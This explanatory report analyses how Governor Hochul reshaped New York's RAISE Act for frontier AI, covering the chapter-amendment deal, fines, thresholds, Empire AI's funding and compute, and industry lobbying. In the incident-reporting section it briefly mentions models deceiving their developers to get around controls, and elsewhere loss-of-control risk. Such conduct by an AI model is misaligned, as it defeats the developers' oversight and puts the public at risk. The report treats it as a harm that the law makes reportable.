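# Governor Hochul's AI economic agenda and the politics of New York's frontier AI law

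## What Hochul changed in New York's AI safety bill, and the explanations offered

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act sets safety rules for the companies developing the most powerful artificial intelligence models. The state legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed it on 19 December 2025, but only after legislators promised to rewrite it to resemble SB 53, a less demanding California law. People who followed the negotiations still disagree about why she wanted the rewrite.

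Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, sponsored the bill. Bores was running for Congress in Manhattan while the bill awaited the governor's decision, and opponents of the bill made it an issue in that race.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, like those OpenAI and Anthropic build. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so New York and California use computing power as a proxy and cover models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Such laws address rare disasters rather than most of what people complain about in AI, such as biased hiring software. The June bill defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model doing, without meaningful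 human intervention, what would be a crime if a human did it. Developers must publish a plan for managing such risks and tell the state when something goes wrong, or face fines.

### How a governor can change a bill that has already passed

New York's constitution lets a governor sign or veto a bill but not edit it, and lets two-thirds of each house override a veto (New York State Senate, *Action by governor on legislative bills; reconsideration after veto*, 2014). Governors get changes through a bargain called a chapter amendment. *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About "Chapter Amendments"* (2023), by the government-reform group Reinvent Albany, explains that the governor signs the bill and, in exchange, the legislature passes a second bill in the next session that changes the first. The talks are private, and the legislature's promise is not legally binding. Governors do not always threaten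 a veto outright, but veteran legislators told City & State that the risk of one is always there (*How chapter amendments are helping Gov. Kathy Hochul keep legislators happy*, 2021). An override is unlikely. The law firm Cozen O'Connor's *New York Note* (2025) pointed out that the Senate no longer had a supermajority, and New York Focus' *Here's Every Bill That Kathy Hochul Vetoed in 2025* (2025) called overrides unheard of in Albany.

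Hochul often uses this leverage. By New York Focus's count, she vetoed 140 of the 856 bills that passed in 2025 and negotiated amendments to another 88, which made her more aggressive than any of her recent predecessors. This habit explains why she would demand changes to the RAISE Act, but not why she asked legislators to replace their text with another state's.

### The bill, the redline and the deal

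Both houses passed the bill on 12 June 2025, but it did not reach Hochul until December. On 9 December she sent back a redline, a marked-up copy stating her terms. According to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, it replaced the original text with language nearly identical to SB 53. Talks stalled at first, but produced a deal a day before her 20 December deadline to decide on the bill.

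The table compares the three versions. The first column follows the bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), and the last follows the amending bill that carried out the deal, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The middle column has weaker support because it relies on press accounts of the redline. The main accounts are Issie Lapowsky's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act...*, written for the AI news outlet Transformer and based on interviews with two people who had read the document, and City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025).

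| | Bill as passed, June 2025 | Hochul's redline, 9 December 2025 | Deal signed on 19 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the full set of duties | Over $100 million spent on training compute | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
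| Maximum fines | $10 million; $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million | $1 million; $3 million for repeat violations |
| New state office | No; reports go to the attorney general and the homeland security division | None reported | Yes, inside the Department of Financial Services |

Removing the release ban narrowed the grounds on which the attorney general can sue. The June bill would have let the attorney general sue over a dangerous release even if the developer's own safety plan allowed it, and seek a court order as well as a fine. The amended law lets the attorney general seek fines from a large developer that breaks its own published plan, fails to report an incident or makes misleading statements about risk. A developer can therefore comply by writing an undemanding plan, following it and reporting honestly.

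The switch from compute to revenue matters mostly for companies that spend heavily and earn little, such as a startup that puts billions from investors into training before it sells much. The June bill would have applied all its rules to such a company. The amended law requires it only to file a basic report on each new model and to report incidents, and only large developers can be fined for breaking those rules. City & State noted that Chinese developers also generally operate at lower revenue. The June bill also covered some models made by "knowledge distillation", in which a developer trains a smaller model on the output of a larger one. One of Lapowsky's sources objected that the redline "let China off the hook" by dropping that clause.

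The sponsors won stronger incident-reporting rules than the governor first offered, though the gain was smaller than the table suggests. They restored the 72-hour deadline and the duty to report when a developer reasonably believes an incident has happened. According to City & State, the redline had required a report only once an incident had definitely happened. But the amended law kept California's definition of an incident. The June bill made the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) reportable if it gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk, whereas the amended law requires a report only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury as a result. Most of the other categories also require actual harm. The exception is when a model, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises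 the risk of catastrophe.

Accounts conflict on whether the redline kept the incident-reporting requirement. A person familiar with the talks told Axios that the redline had removed it, whereas City & State described a 15-day reporting deadline. City & State's account is more likely right, because the redline copied SB 53, which has a 15-day deadline. Axios' source may have meant that the redline removed the requirement to report incidents before any harm occurs, which is how Lapowsky's sources described the change.

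The top fine for a first violation fell by 90 percent. Hochul reportedly preferred a flat $1 million but conceded a $3 million maximum for repeat violations, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Either amount is small for a company with $500 million in revenue.

The new office could be the sponsors' most valuable gain. Large developers fund it through fees and must file a statement with it naming their main owners before they may develop or operate a frontier model in New York. The office can write regulations and consider further reporting requirements. The law firm Cooley notes in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) that California gave its own agency no comparable power. Gounardes cited the office when he told City & State that New York now had "the strongest law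 in the country". That claim is hard to reconcile with the law's lack of whistleblower protections, which California's law includes.

Some published comparisons overstate what Hochul removed. Cooley lists an annual independent audit and a whistleblower section among the provisions she cut, and Davis Wright Tremaine also describes an audit requirement. Neither provision was in the bill the legislature passed. The rewrite also added duties that the June bill lacked. Developers must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, and large developers must send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Both duties came from California. "Watered down" fairly describes the changes to the ban, the coverage and the fines, but not the law as a whole.

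### From signature to enforcement

Hochul signed the June bill unamended on 19 December, and her approval memo recorded the promise to amend it. Legislators introduced the amending bill on 6 January 2026, it passed the second chamber on 11 March, and she signed it on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The stricter June text took effect on 19 March, the ninetieth day after it became law, so it was technically in force for eight days.

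The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and enforcement begins then. The new office, now named the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), has opened registration for large developers, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). On 17 November 2026 Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law. The unit will also pursue digital scams and privacy threats, according to a FingerLakes1.com staff report, *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026).

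### Four explanations, and the evidence for them

Four accounts of the rewrite are in circulation, and they do not exclude one another.

- Hochul wanted to protect New York's AI economy, in which she had invested public money through the research consortium Empire AI, and feared that rules stricter than California's would send companies elsewhere.
- AI companies and their investors moved her, through lobbying, campaign donations and the threat of hostile spending by Leading the Future, a super PAC network (political committees that may spend without limit but may not coordinate with candidates).
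- She faced re-election in November 2026 and wanted to run as the governor who had signed an AI safety law, without making rich enemies in the process.
- She wanted the two largest Democratic-led technology states to share one standard, which could serve as a national model and would be harder for the Trump administration to attack as a patchwork.

Hochul gave two explanations on the record. In the approval memo, which Berman and Oberfield (2025) quote in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". In her press release, which Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* also quoted, she praised the law for "creating a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". The complaint about vagueness fits part of the rewrite. "Unreasonable risk" is open to interpretation, and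 the amended law replaces a loose description of the safety plan with a list of ten topics it must cover. But vagueness cannot explain the lower fines or the revenue threshold, since the June bill's dollar figures were specific. Wanting a common benchmark explains more of the changes, but it is also the reason a governor would most like to give in public, so it may not have been her only one.

Nearly everything known about the redline comes from unnamed sources, and how far to trust them depends on what they were able to see. One of Lapowsky's sources, who had read the redline, said of Hochul, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her." That person knew the document at first hand but was openly guessing about the motive. Lapowsky's sources also clearly preferred the stronger bill, which doesn't make them wrong about what the redline contained but is a reason for caution about their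 explanations of why Hochul weakened the bill.

The timing of the redline is more useful for ruling out causes than for identifying them. That week, Leading the Future began running advertisements against Bores that attacked the RAISE Act, and President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. But the constitution gives the governor ten days, Sundays excepted, once a bill reaches her, so a December decision was bound to coincide with other events that month. The long wait since June also has an ordinary explanation, because California's governor, Gavin Newsom, did not sign SB 53 until 29 September, and before that there was no California law to copy. Trump signed his order on 11 December, two days after the redline, so the signed order cannot have prompted it, although he had already announced that it was coming.

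AI companies had been urging New York to follow SB 53 more closely, and Hochul proposed almost exactly that. We can't infer her motive from her redline alone. She may have given in to the companies, but she may also have been worried about investment, wanted a law she could campaign on, or sincerely believed that two big states should have the same rules.

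## Empire AI and the courting of AI investment

Hochul was courting AI investment well before legislators passed the RAISE Act. In January 2024 she proposed Empire AI, a computing center in Buffalo for New York's universities to share. Her goal was "nothing short of making New York the global leader in AI research", a line the trade association Tech:NYC quoted in its *Memo of Support* (2024) when it urged legislators to fund the center. The RAISE Act did not threaten Empire AI, which weakens the argument that she rewrote the bill to protect New York's AI economy. But the project did give her allies in the technology industry and a reputation to protect.

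### How the consortium works

AI research needs large numbers of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once, and few universities can afford enough of them. Empire AI's members buy them together. The seven founders were the state and city university systems (SUNY and CUNY), Columbia, Cornell, New York University, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and the Flatiron Institute, a research center run by the Simons Foundation. Three more members joined in 2025: Mount Sinai's Icahn School of Medicine, the University of Rochester and the Rochester Institute of Technology.

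Empire AI is a New York non-profit corporation with its own bylaws and board, according to the Office of Governor Hochul's *Governor Hochul Launches First Phase of Empire AI* (2024). It is formally independent, but the state has considerable influence over it. SUNY's trustees authorized the lease of its site on the Buffalo campus, according to the procurement database CivicIQ. Empire State Development, the state's economic development agency, approves grants to it, including $40 million for its second machine, as reported by the Central New York Business Journal.

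Tom Secunda, a co-founder of the financial data company Bloomberg and one of Empire AI's main donors, chairs its board. The members listed in early 2025 included officials from six of the project's universities, Hochul's former counsel Elizabeth Fine, and Douglas Grose of NY CREATES, the non-profit that runs the state's chip research complex in Albany. No company that trains frontier models had a seat.

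Each member institution gets an equal share of computing time and divides it among its researchers' projects, according to Empire AI's *Institutional allocations and job scheduling/preemption*. Time is measured in "service units". One unit equals an hour on one chip in the first machine, Alpha, or half an hour on one of the faster chips in the second, Beta. *Service units and allocations for Alpha+Beta* (2025), by Robert Harrison, then the interim executive director, puts the two machines' combined supply at about 6.3 million units a year and each institution's share at 700,000. If a member splits its share among 35 projects, each gets about 20,000 units, enough to run two or three Alpha chips all year.

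Members set their own terms. Researchers at the University at Buffalo apply for part of SUNY's share, according to the university's *Empire AI Cluster Information*. Columbia starts each project with up to 2,000 units and charges 25 cents a unit, half the full price, according to its *Empire AI*. Only full-time staff whom Columbia allows to lead research projects can apply.

Companies have no share of their own, so a company that wants to benefit has to work with a university. Tech:NYC had told legislators in a memo that small and mid-size businesses would be able to develop and use AI "in partnership with the consortium".

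Most of the work is ordinary science that used to take too long. Jeremy Blackburn at Binghamton University studies hate speech in millions of social media posts. Empire AI estimated that the analysis would take more than 20 years on his lab's computers, compared with 10 to 15 weeks on Alpha. Thomas Grant at Buffalo, who trains a model to predict how proteins change shape, told the consultants at HR&A Advisors that the time for a training round had fallen from three months to a day or two. A few projects involve language models. Kilian Weinberger at Cornell, for instance, is trying to make them easier to control.

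### Where the money comes from

Published figures for Empire AI seem to conflict, mainly because officials sometimes count SUNY's contribution as state money and sometimes list it separately. The fiscal 2025 budget, which legislators passed in April 2024, provided $250 million in state capital. SUNY added $25 million over ten years, for the total of $275 million that the Central New York Business Journal and other outlets reported as the state's investment. Member institutions and donors promised at least $125 million more, bringing the plan to the advertised $400 million.

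Tech:NYC's memo also put the cost at roughly $400 million, but the contributions it lists add up to $427.5 million. The memo probably counted some money twice. It listed $25 million from CUNY separately, although CUNY was one of the founding institutions behind the $125 million, and $2.5 million for SUNY's operating costs, which equals one year of SUNY's ten-year pledge. Without those two items, the total is $400 million.

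Hochul then asked for another $90 million in the fiscal 2026 budget, and legislators approved it in May 2025. New members were to add $50 million, and SUNY was to add $25 million over ten years.

| | First round, fiscal 2025 | Second round, fiscal 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| State capital | $250 million | $90 million | $340 million |
| SUNY, over ten years | $25 million | $25 million | $50 million |
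| Other members and donors | At least $125 million | $50 million | At least $175 million |
| Total | At least $400 million | $165 million | At least $565 million |

Hochul describes Empire AI's funding as "over $500 million", including "up to" $340 million in state capital, as Nealon (2025) reported in *Empire AI, housed at UB, awarded $40 million, Gov. Hochul says*. The state has authorized that $340 million but has not necessarily spent it. Including SUNY's contribution, the public share is about 69 percent.

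Actual spending has been much lower. *Empire AI Impact Analysis* (2025), which HR&A Advisors prepared for a group called Friends of Empire AI, put planned construction and equipment costs from 2024 to 2027 at $196 million. Alpha accounted for $14 million of that, Beta for $42 million and the permanent center, Gamma, for $140 million. Only Alpha and Beta were running by December 2026, so about a tenth of the $565 million had gone to working computers. The plan left further equipment purchases until after 2027.

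Empire AI is small as a jobs program. HR&A estimated that the $196 million would support 750 job-years (a job-year is one job lasting one year), most of them from building Gamma. More than half the money, $106 million, would leave New York, because most computing equipment is made elsewhere.

HR&A's case for the project rests instead on a potential gain of $266 million a year in research productivity. HR&A estimated that companies in three New York industries spend about $22 billion a year on research and development. It then applied an extra 1.2 percentage points of productivity growth, which the economists Tamay Besiroglu, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Neil Thompson had projected from the use of AI in research generally. The calculation thus attributes the whole gain expected from AI to one academic computing center. HR&A did say that tools from Empire AI would have to become standard in those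 industries. That seems unlikely when companies can buy AI tools from many other suppliers, so the $266 million is better read as an upper limit than as a forecast.

Even if the estimate were right, the return would come from university research and would not depend on whether OpenAI or Anthropic liked New York's safety law.

### What was running by late 2026

The Simons Foundation supplied Alpha, which let research begin in October 2024, long before the permanent center was ready. Alpha started with 13 servers of eight Nvidia chips each and ranked 243rd among the world's supercomputers. It filled up within months, and by early 2025 it had 85 projects and more than 250 approved researchers. Empire AI expanded it to 24 servers in fall 2025.

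Beta was the first big machine the state paid for. It has 288 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and cost $40 million, slightly less than HR&A's figure. It came fully online in August 2026, when more than 300 projects were waiting to use it. The Office of Governor Hochul's *Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online* (2026) reports that Beta has 11 times Alpha's capacity for training models and 40 times its capacity for running them. The governor's office called it the most powerful academic research computer in the country.

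Beta was late. Empire AI announced Beta's "launch" in 2025, but the project was then at the funding and purchasing stage, and HR&A still expected it to start in early 2026.

Gamma has fallen further behind schedule. In 2025 Empire AI promised to finish the permanent center in 2026. HR&A's December 2025 study gave a date of 2027. In August 2026 the governor's office gave the end of 2027 and said construction was continuing, but Hochul did not break ground until 19 November 2026. The 46,000-square-foot building should now start operating in late summer 2028, according to the University at Buffalo's *Breaking ground on Empire AI's permanent home* (2026).

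Finger Lakes Daily News reported that the state power authority has approved 15 megawatts for Empire AI. That is well below the 50-megawatt threshold for Hochul's July 2026 pause on permits for new hyperscale data centers, and her order also exempts research facilities.

### Chip subsidies and the Tesla supercomputer

Empire AI was a modest part of the state's effort to attract technology companies. In 2022 the state offered the memory-chip maker Micron up to $5.5 billion in tax credits to build factories near Syracuse. The budget that created Empire AI also put $500 million toward a $10 billion partnership for chip research, nearly twice what it gave Empire AI's Buffalo center.

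The state separately awarded the University at Albany $75 million, half of it to expand its AI supercomputing. The Altamont Enterprise's *'We have to be bold'* reports that Hochul attended the supercomputer's unveiling and called AI "a race for knowledge, wealth, prosperity, and power". Her administration has also started programs to help AI startups raise capital, according to the Office of Governor Hochul's *Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI SUNY Campus Partnerships* (2026).

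The biggest private AI project she announced for Buffalo failed. Buffalo Rising (2024) reported that in January 2024, alongside Empire AI, she said Tesla would install a $500 million supercomputer called Dojo at its factory in the city. Dojo was to process video and other data from Tesla's cars to improve their self-driving software, and Tesla planned to install it over five years, according to the trade publication Manufacturing Dive. The promised investment exceeded everything the state had committed to Empire AI.

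The state had spent almost $1 billion to build and equip that factory under Hochul's predecessor, Andrew Cuomo, and rented it to Tesla for $1 a year. In return, Tesla had promised 3,460 jobs across New York, but it reported only 2,883 at the end of 2024. The state could have charged penalties of up to $41.2 million, but it negotiated a new lease instead. A January 2025 draft lowered the jobs requirement to 3,000 and raised the rent to $2 million a year and eventually $5 million. Tesla's spending on Dojo was a central part of the deal.

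In August 2025 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, shut down Dojo and turned to another supercomputer at Tesla's plant in Austin, Texas. Kevin Younis, chief operating officer of Empire State Development, said the state had not known that Tesla still intended to invest in a supercomputer using other companies' chips. "It's been fits and starts," he said in WRVO's *NY talks over Tesla Buffalo plant sputter in 'fits and starts'* (2025). As of November 2025 the state was still asking Tesla to put some kind of computer in Buffalo, and the two sides had no new lease.

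This happened four months before the redline. Losing a flagship AI project to Texas could have made Hochul more anxious about how AI companies saw New York, although there is no direct evidence that she connected the two. Safety regulation doesn't explain the loss. Tesla changed its plans for its own chips, and the RAISE Act dealt with general-purpose models, not driving software. Buffalo lost the project despite cheap rent and patience over missed job targets.

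New York City's AI companies, by contrast, grew there without any comparable deal with the state. OpenAI and Anthropic both have offices in the city. In a letter that the R Street Institute published as *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, trade groups opposing the RAISE Act cited Tech:NYC's count of more than 2,000 AI startups in New York, including 35 worth at least $1 billion. Those numbers help explain why a governor would listen to the industry, but they are a poor measure of the bill's direct reach, because very few startups spend $100 million training a model.

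### Could the June bill have reached Empire AI?

If Hochul had let the June bill take effect as written, it would have applied only to "large developers", those that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. A model normally had to cost more than $100 million in computing to count as a frontier model, as the law firm Hunton explains in *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025).

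Beta cost $40 million. Even with Alpha added, the hardware comes to about $56 million, a little over half the threshold.

Purchase price is a crude test, though, because the bill counted spending on training, not the price of machines. The price of equivalent cloud computing is a better test. Harrison's guide puts the cost of 20,000 service units on Amazon's cloud at an estimated $80,000, or about $4 a unit. At that price, a full year of computing on Alpha and Beta is worth about $25 million. To reach $100 million, the consortium would have to use both machines only to train frontier models for four years.

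The bill's other threshold, 10²⁶ operations for a single model, is just as far off. Each Blackwell chip in Beta can do roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in AI training. All 288 chips together could do about 7 × 10¹⁷, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take more than four years at full speed, and real training runs usually reach less than half that speed.

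The bill's duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on frontier training, so meeting its lower threshold for distilled models would not have been enough on its own. A distilled model counted as a frontier model once a developer had spent at least $5 million on it. A determined group of researchers could use that much computing, since at Harrison's prices $5 million is only a fifth of what Alpha and Beta can do in a year.

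Gamma could come closer, because HR&A expected it to be at least five times as capable as Alpha and Beta, which would make a year of its computing time worth about $125 million. But a 10²⁶-operation run would occupy all of Gamma for well over a year, and hundreds of projects would have to wait.

The bill also exempted accredited colleges and universities from being treated as large developers when they did academic research, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). Davis Wright Tremaine adds that the exemption did not cover research that a university later assigned to someone else, which would have stopped a company from using a university to avoid the law. Read literally, the exemption did not cover Empire AI, which is a corporation, or the Flatiron Institute, which is not a college. That would have mattered only if one of them had crossed the spending threshold.

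Legislators had moved to protect Empire AI before Hochul proposed doing so in her redline. A draft of the bill from before passage exempted the consortium, and the trade groups objected in their letter. "While we support EmpireAI," they wrote, "exempting it begs the question". They asked why any AI models should be exempt if the technology was dangerous enough to regulate. The argument is weak as applied to Empire AI, which had no machine able to train the kind of model the bill covered.

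The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the law, exempts academic research at New York's accredited colleges and separately exempts "the Empire AI consortium" by name. California's SB 53 has no such academic exemption, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, so this is one of the places where New York did not copy it.

The exemption also matters more in the amended law than it would have in the June bill. Large private universities take in far more than the $500 million a year that Hochul's revenue test requires. Without an exemption, such a university would owe the full set of duties as soon as it trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, though Empire AI's machines make that unlikely soon.

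So the June bill would not have applied to Empire AI. If Hochul's only worry had been her computing center, one added sentence would have addressed it, without lowering the fines or removing the ban on unreasonably risky releases.

### What still connects the program to the rewrite

Tech:NYC's memo asked both houses of the legislature to include Hochul's $250 million in the 2024 budget. The group's members would get no computing time, but the memo listed other benefits they could expect, such as a larger supply of trained AI workers and a New York more attractive to chip manufacturers. These benefits gave technology companies good reason to want a governor who spent money this way.

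The alliance lasted. When Alpha launched in October 2024, Tech:NYC's president, Julie Samuels, praised Hochul's leadership. In June 2026, less than three months after Hochul signed the amended RAISE Act, Tech:NYC and HR&A hosted a panel on how Empire AI came together. Samuels appeared with Carolyn Dee of the governor's office. Empire AI's director called Dee "a key policy partner since before launch" in *Empire AI Newsletter, June 2026* (Keshav, 2026). Cornell and NYU, two of the universities in Empire AI, also have industry ties through the AI Alliance, a group of technology companies and universities that campaigned against the RAISE Act.

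This is good evidence that Tech:NYC had a friendly working relationship with Hochul's office before negotiations over the bill began, but it is not evidence of a quid pro quo. The memo dates from 2024, before legislators were considering the RAISE Act, and a trade association would have supported a state-funded AI center whatever it expected from the governor later.

Hochul's own reputation may have mattered more than any favor she owed. She had spent two years telling audiences that New York could lead in AI. When Rochester's universities joined the consortium, she said the United States was in a race "with China and the rest of the world", as the Rochester Beacon reported in *UR, RIT join artificial intelligence consortium*. Such statements gave her more to lose if companies called her state hostile to AI, even if none left. This seems the most plausible way Empire AI could have influenced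 the rewrite, but it is an inference from her speeches and spending, and she has not said so herself.

Empire AI also gave Hochul arguments for a stricter law. In 2024 her office justified the project partly by warning that large technology companies controlled too much of the world's computing power, with "enormous implications for AI safety". In 2025 she praised its researchers for being "focused on purpose, not profit". She could have signed a tougher bill and cited the Buffalo project as evidence that she was not anti-technology.

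Some people around Empire AI supported AI safety work. Secunda, its chair, led a group of donors who gave $30 million for a center at Binghamton University to study whether advanced AI systems are safe and trustworthy, and SUNY added $25 million. The center is expected to bring together more than 80 scientists, according to a FingerLakes1.com staff report, *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026).

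## The case for matching California to protect New York's AI economy

The June bill would not have applied to Empire AI, so the economic case for Hochul's rewrite depends on what the bill would have done to private companies. Hochul never set that case out in full. On 8 December, the day before she sent the redline, she told reporters, "We are an AI supportive state", according to WSKG's *Gov. Kathy Hochul wants to soften New York's AI bill*. Her complaint that the bill lacked specificity and her praise for a "unified benchmark" matched arguments the industry had been making for months.

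Supporters of matching California argue that an AI company sells the same model across the country, so it has to obey every state's rules at once. California already had rules, and a different set in New York would raise costs without clearly making anyone safer. The worst of New York's rules, they say, would have been the ban on releasing models that pose an "unreasonable risk", because no company could tell in advance which releases the attorney general would challenge. Developers who publish their models for anyone to download would suffer most, since they cannot control later uses. New York would lose jobs, because some companies would keep their best models out of the state, leaving startups without the tools they build on, and others would put their next office in a state with lighter rules.

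About 30 investors, including Fred Wilson of Union Square Ventures and Ron Conway of SV Angel, wrote to legislative leaders on 29 May 2025. In their letter, which appeared in Empire Report's *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation* (2025), they said New York City's AI companies had received more than $27 billion in funding since 2019 and warned that "stringent and uncertain regulations" would push companies to other states and countries. After the bill passed, Tech:NYC (2025) said the legislation would "squander our state's position as a leader in AI".

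Two op-eds cited Empire AI, Hochul's own project, in opposing the RAISE Act. In amNewYork's *AI Research and Investment Face Regulatory Headwinds if RAISE Act Becomes Law*, Cameron Miller, who teaches management at Syracuse University, praised Empire AI and argued that the bill's exemption for academic research was too ambiguous to protect partnerships between universities and companies. River Journal's *As Westchester Embraces AI, The RAISE Act Threatens to Hold Us Back* opened with the $40 million Hochul had announced for Empire AI's Beta machine.

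Miller's examples don't support his warning. He cited a cancer finding by Google DeepMind and Yale, and OpenAI's partnerships with 15 research institutions. The June bill placed its duties on whoever trained the model. Whether Google and OpenAI had those duties would have depended on their own spending, and a university that used their models would have had none. The bill also did not require anyone's approval before a release, although Miller worried about delays while developers "await government approval".

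In the spring letters, the investors asked legislators to reconsider the audit and liability provisions, and the trade groups opposed the bill outright. None of the letters asked New York to copy California, which had not yet passed its law. The industry could offer Hochul a compromise between a veto and the legislature's text only after Newsom signed SB 53 in September. By December, Julie Samuels of Tech:NYC was telling WSKG that California's law was workable and that New York should copy it.

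### The cost of two sets of rules

Companies complain about a "patchwork" of state laws. A second state's law can cost them money by being stricter than the first or merely by being different. California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents and New York's 72-hour deadline differ only in strictness, because a company that always reports within 72 hours satisfies both. Matching California would save such a company effort only by letting it report later.

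Definitions are a better example of a burden that exists only because the laws differ. The June bill concerned harm to 100 or more people, whereas SB 53 covers risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 in a single incident. SB 53 also covers models that evade their developer's control, which the June bill treated as something to test for but not as a category of disaster. A company would have had to assess each model against both definitions and write a plan that satisfied both laws. The amended law removed this problem. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), the two states now define catastrophic risk identically.

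The June bill also required records that California did not. Developers had to describe their tests in enough detail for outsiders to replicate them, and keep those records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. That takes staff time, but it is a small burden for a company that has spent $100 million on computing. None of the letters included a dollar estimate of the cost of compliance.

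Large developers would have done much of the work required by New York's law anyway. On 19 December, the day Hochul signed the bill, Anthropic published its plan for complying with California's SB 53. The plan covered cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats and loss of control, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state and foreign rules and found that the same few measures recur, including writing and publishing a safety framework. This overlap weakens the claim that New York's paperwork would have been crushing, but it also weakens the case for a separate New York text, since any extra safety would have come only from the parts that differed.

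Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the signing as "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy". But Hochul accepted several differences from California's law that affect compliance, including the new office's fees, its power to add reporting requirements, and ownership statements that large developers must renew every two years. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, call the remaining differences minor but meaningful and emphasize the convergence more. Cooley thinks companies can run one compliance program for both states if they allow for the differences.

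A new office with the power to create more separate New York paperwork was an odd concession if Hochul's overriding aim was to spare companies from it. But the office may let companies meet the incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal standard, a feature she kept from SB 53 that could reduce duplication later.

### Was "unreasonable risk" too vague?

The one-sentence release ban barred large developers from deploying any frontier model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The bill defined critical harm at length but did not define "unreasonable".

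Suppose a company's tests show that a new model would give a trained biologist modest help with a dangerous virus. Under the June text, the company would have to decide for itself whether that help made the risk unreasonable, and whether it mattered that a rival's model already gave the same help. If the company guessed wrong, the attorney general could ask a court to block the release. WSKG reported that lobbyists made this objection directly to Hochul. Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the law strengthened the executive at the legislature's expense.

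In response, Bores told WSKG that a company should not release a model if its own testing shows an unreasonable risk, and compared releasing it anyway to tobacco companies continuing to sell cigarettes they knew caused cancer. He also pointed out in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom* that New York already enforces a standard of this kind. State law requires businesses that hold consumer data to maintain "reasonable" security, and the attorney general sues those that don't.

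The data-security comparison shows that companies can operate under a reasonableness standard. But companies can consult industry standards and past settlements to learn what counts as reasonable data security. There was much less guidance on how much help with a pathogen is too much, and a court order stopping a product launch is more serious than a settlement over a data breach.

In his tobacco argument, Bores also described a narrower rule than the one in his bill. The bill banned a release if it would create an unreasonable risk, whether or not the developer's tests had found one. Legislators could have tied the ban to the developer's own test results or published limits. That would have answered much of the vagueness objection, although it would also have given companies a reason to test less thoroughly. Vagueness is a good reason to change the ban's wording, but it doesn't explain why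 Hochul's redline deleted the ban instead of narrowing it.

Her complaint has more support when applied to the safety plans. In *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, written for the Future of Privacy Forum two months before the redline, Gluck (2025) found California's requirements more prescriptive. The June bill required protections that would "appropriately reduce" risk, and Gluck thought this could give companies more discretion but also leave them less certain about what would satisfy the law. This is better evidence than the lobbyists' letters because Gluck was comparing the two texts rather than campaigning for either.

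The amended law still requires companies to judge which risks are "foreseeable and material." It settles part of the virus example by excluding information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model, so a company can't use the exclusion by pointing to a rival's chatbot. More importantly, a wrong judgment now has less serious consequences for the company. It must publish its reasoning and follow its plan, and the law protects statements about risk that were reasonable and made in good faith.

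### Open models and other people's misuse

Some developers publish their models' weights so that anyone can download, alter and run them. These open models appeal to startups because they cost little and can be adapted. On 10 June, two days before the bill passed, the AI Alliance (2025) told legislative leaders that the bill would probably amount to "a de facto ban" on releasing large open models in the state. The group argued that developers should not be held responsible for what people do with a model after downloading it, because developers cannot monitor that use. The trade groups whose letter the R Street Institute published compared the bill to holding a carmaker responsible for every accident on the road.

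The June text was more careful than that. If a person used a model to cause harm, the harm counted against the developer only under three conditions:

- The developer's activities were a substantial factor in causing the harm.
- The person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities.
- The developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm through a different design, security measures or safety protocols.

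If someone downloaded a model, stripped out its safeguards and used it to make a nerve agent, the second condition would be met only if that misuse was a probable consequence of what the developer did, not merely one the developer could imagine. A carmaker would rarely be responsible for an accident under that test. The bill also gave victims no new right to sue, and it let developers argue that someone else was to blame.

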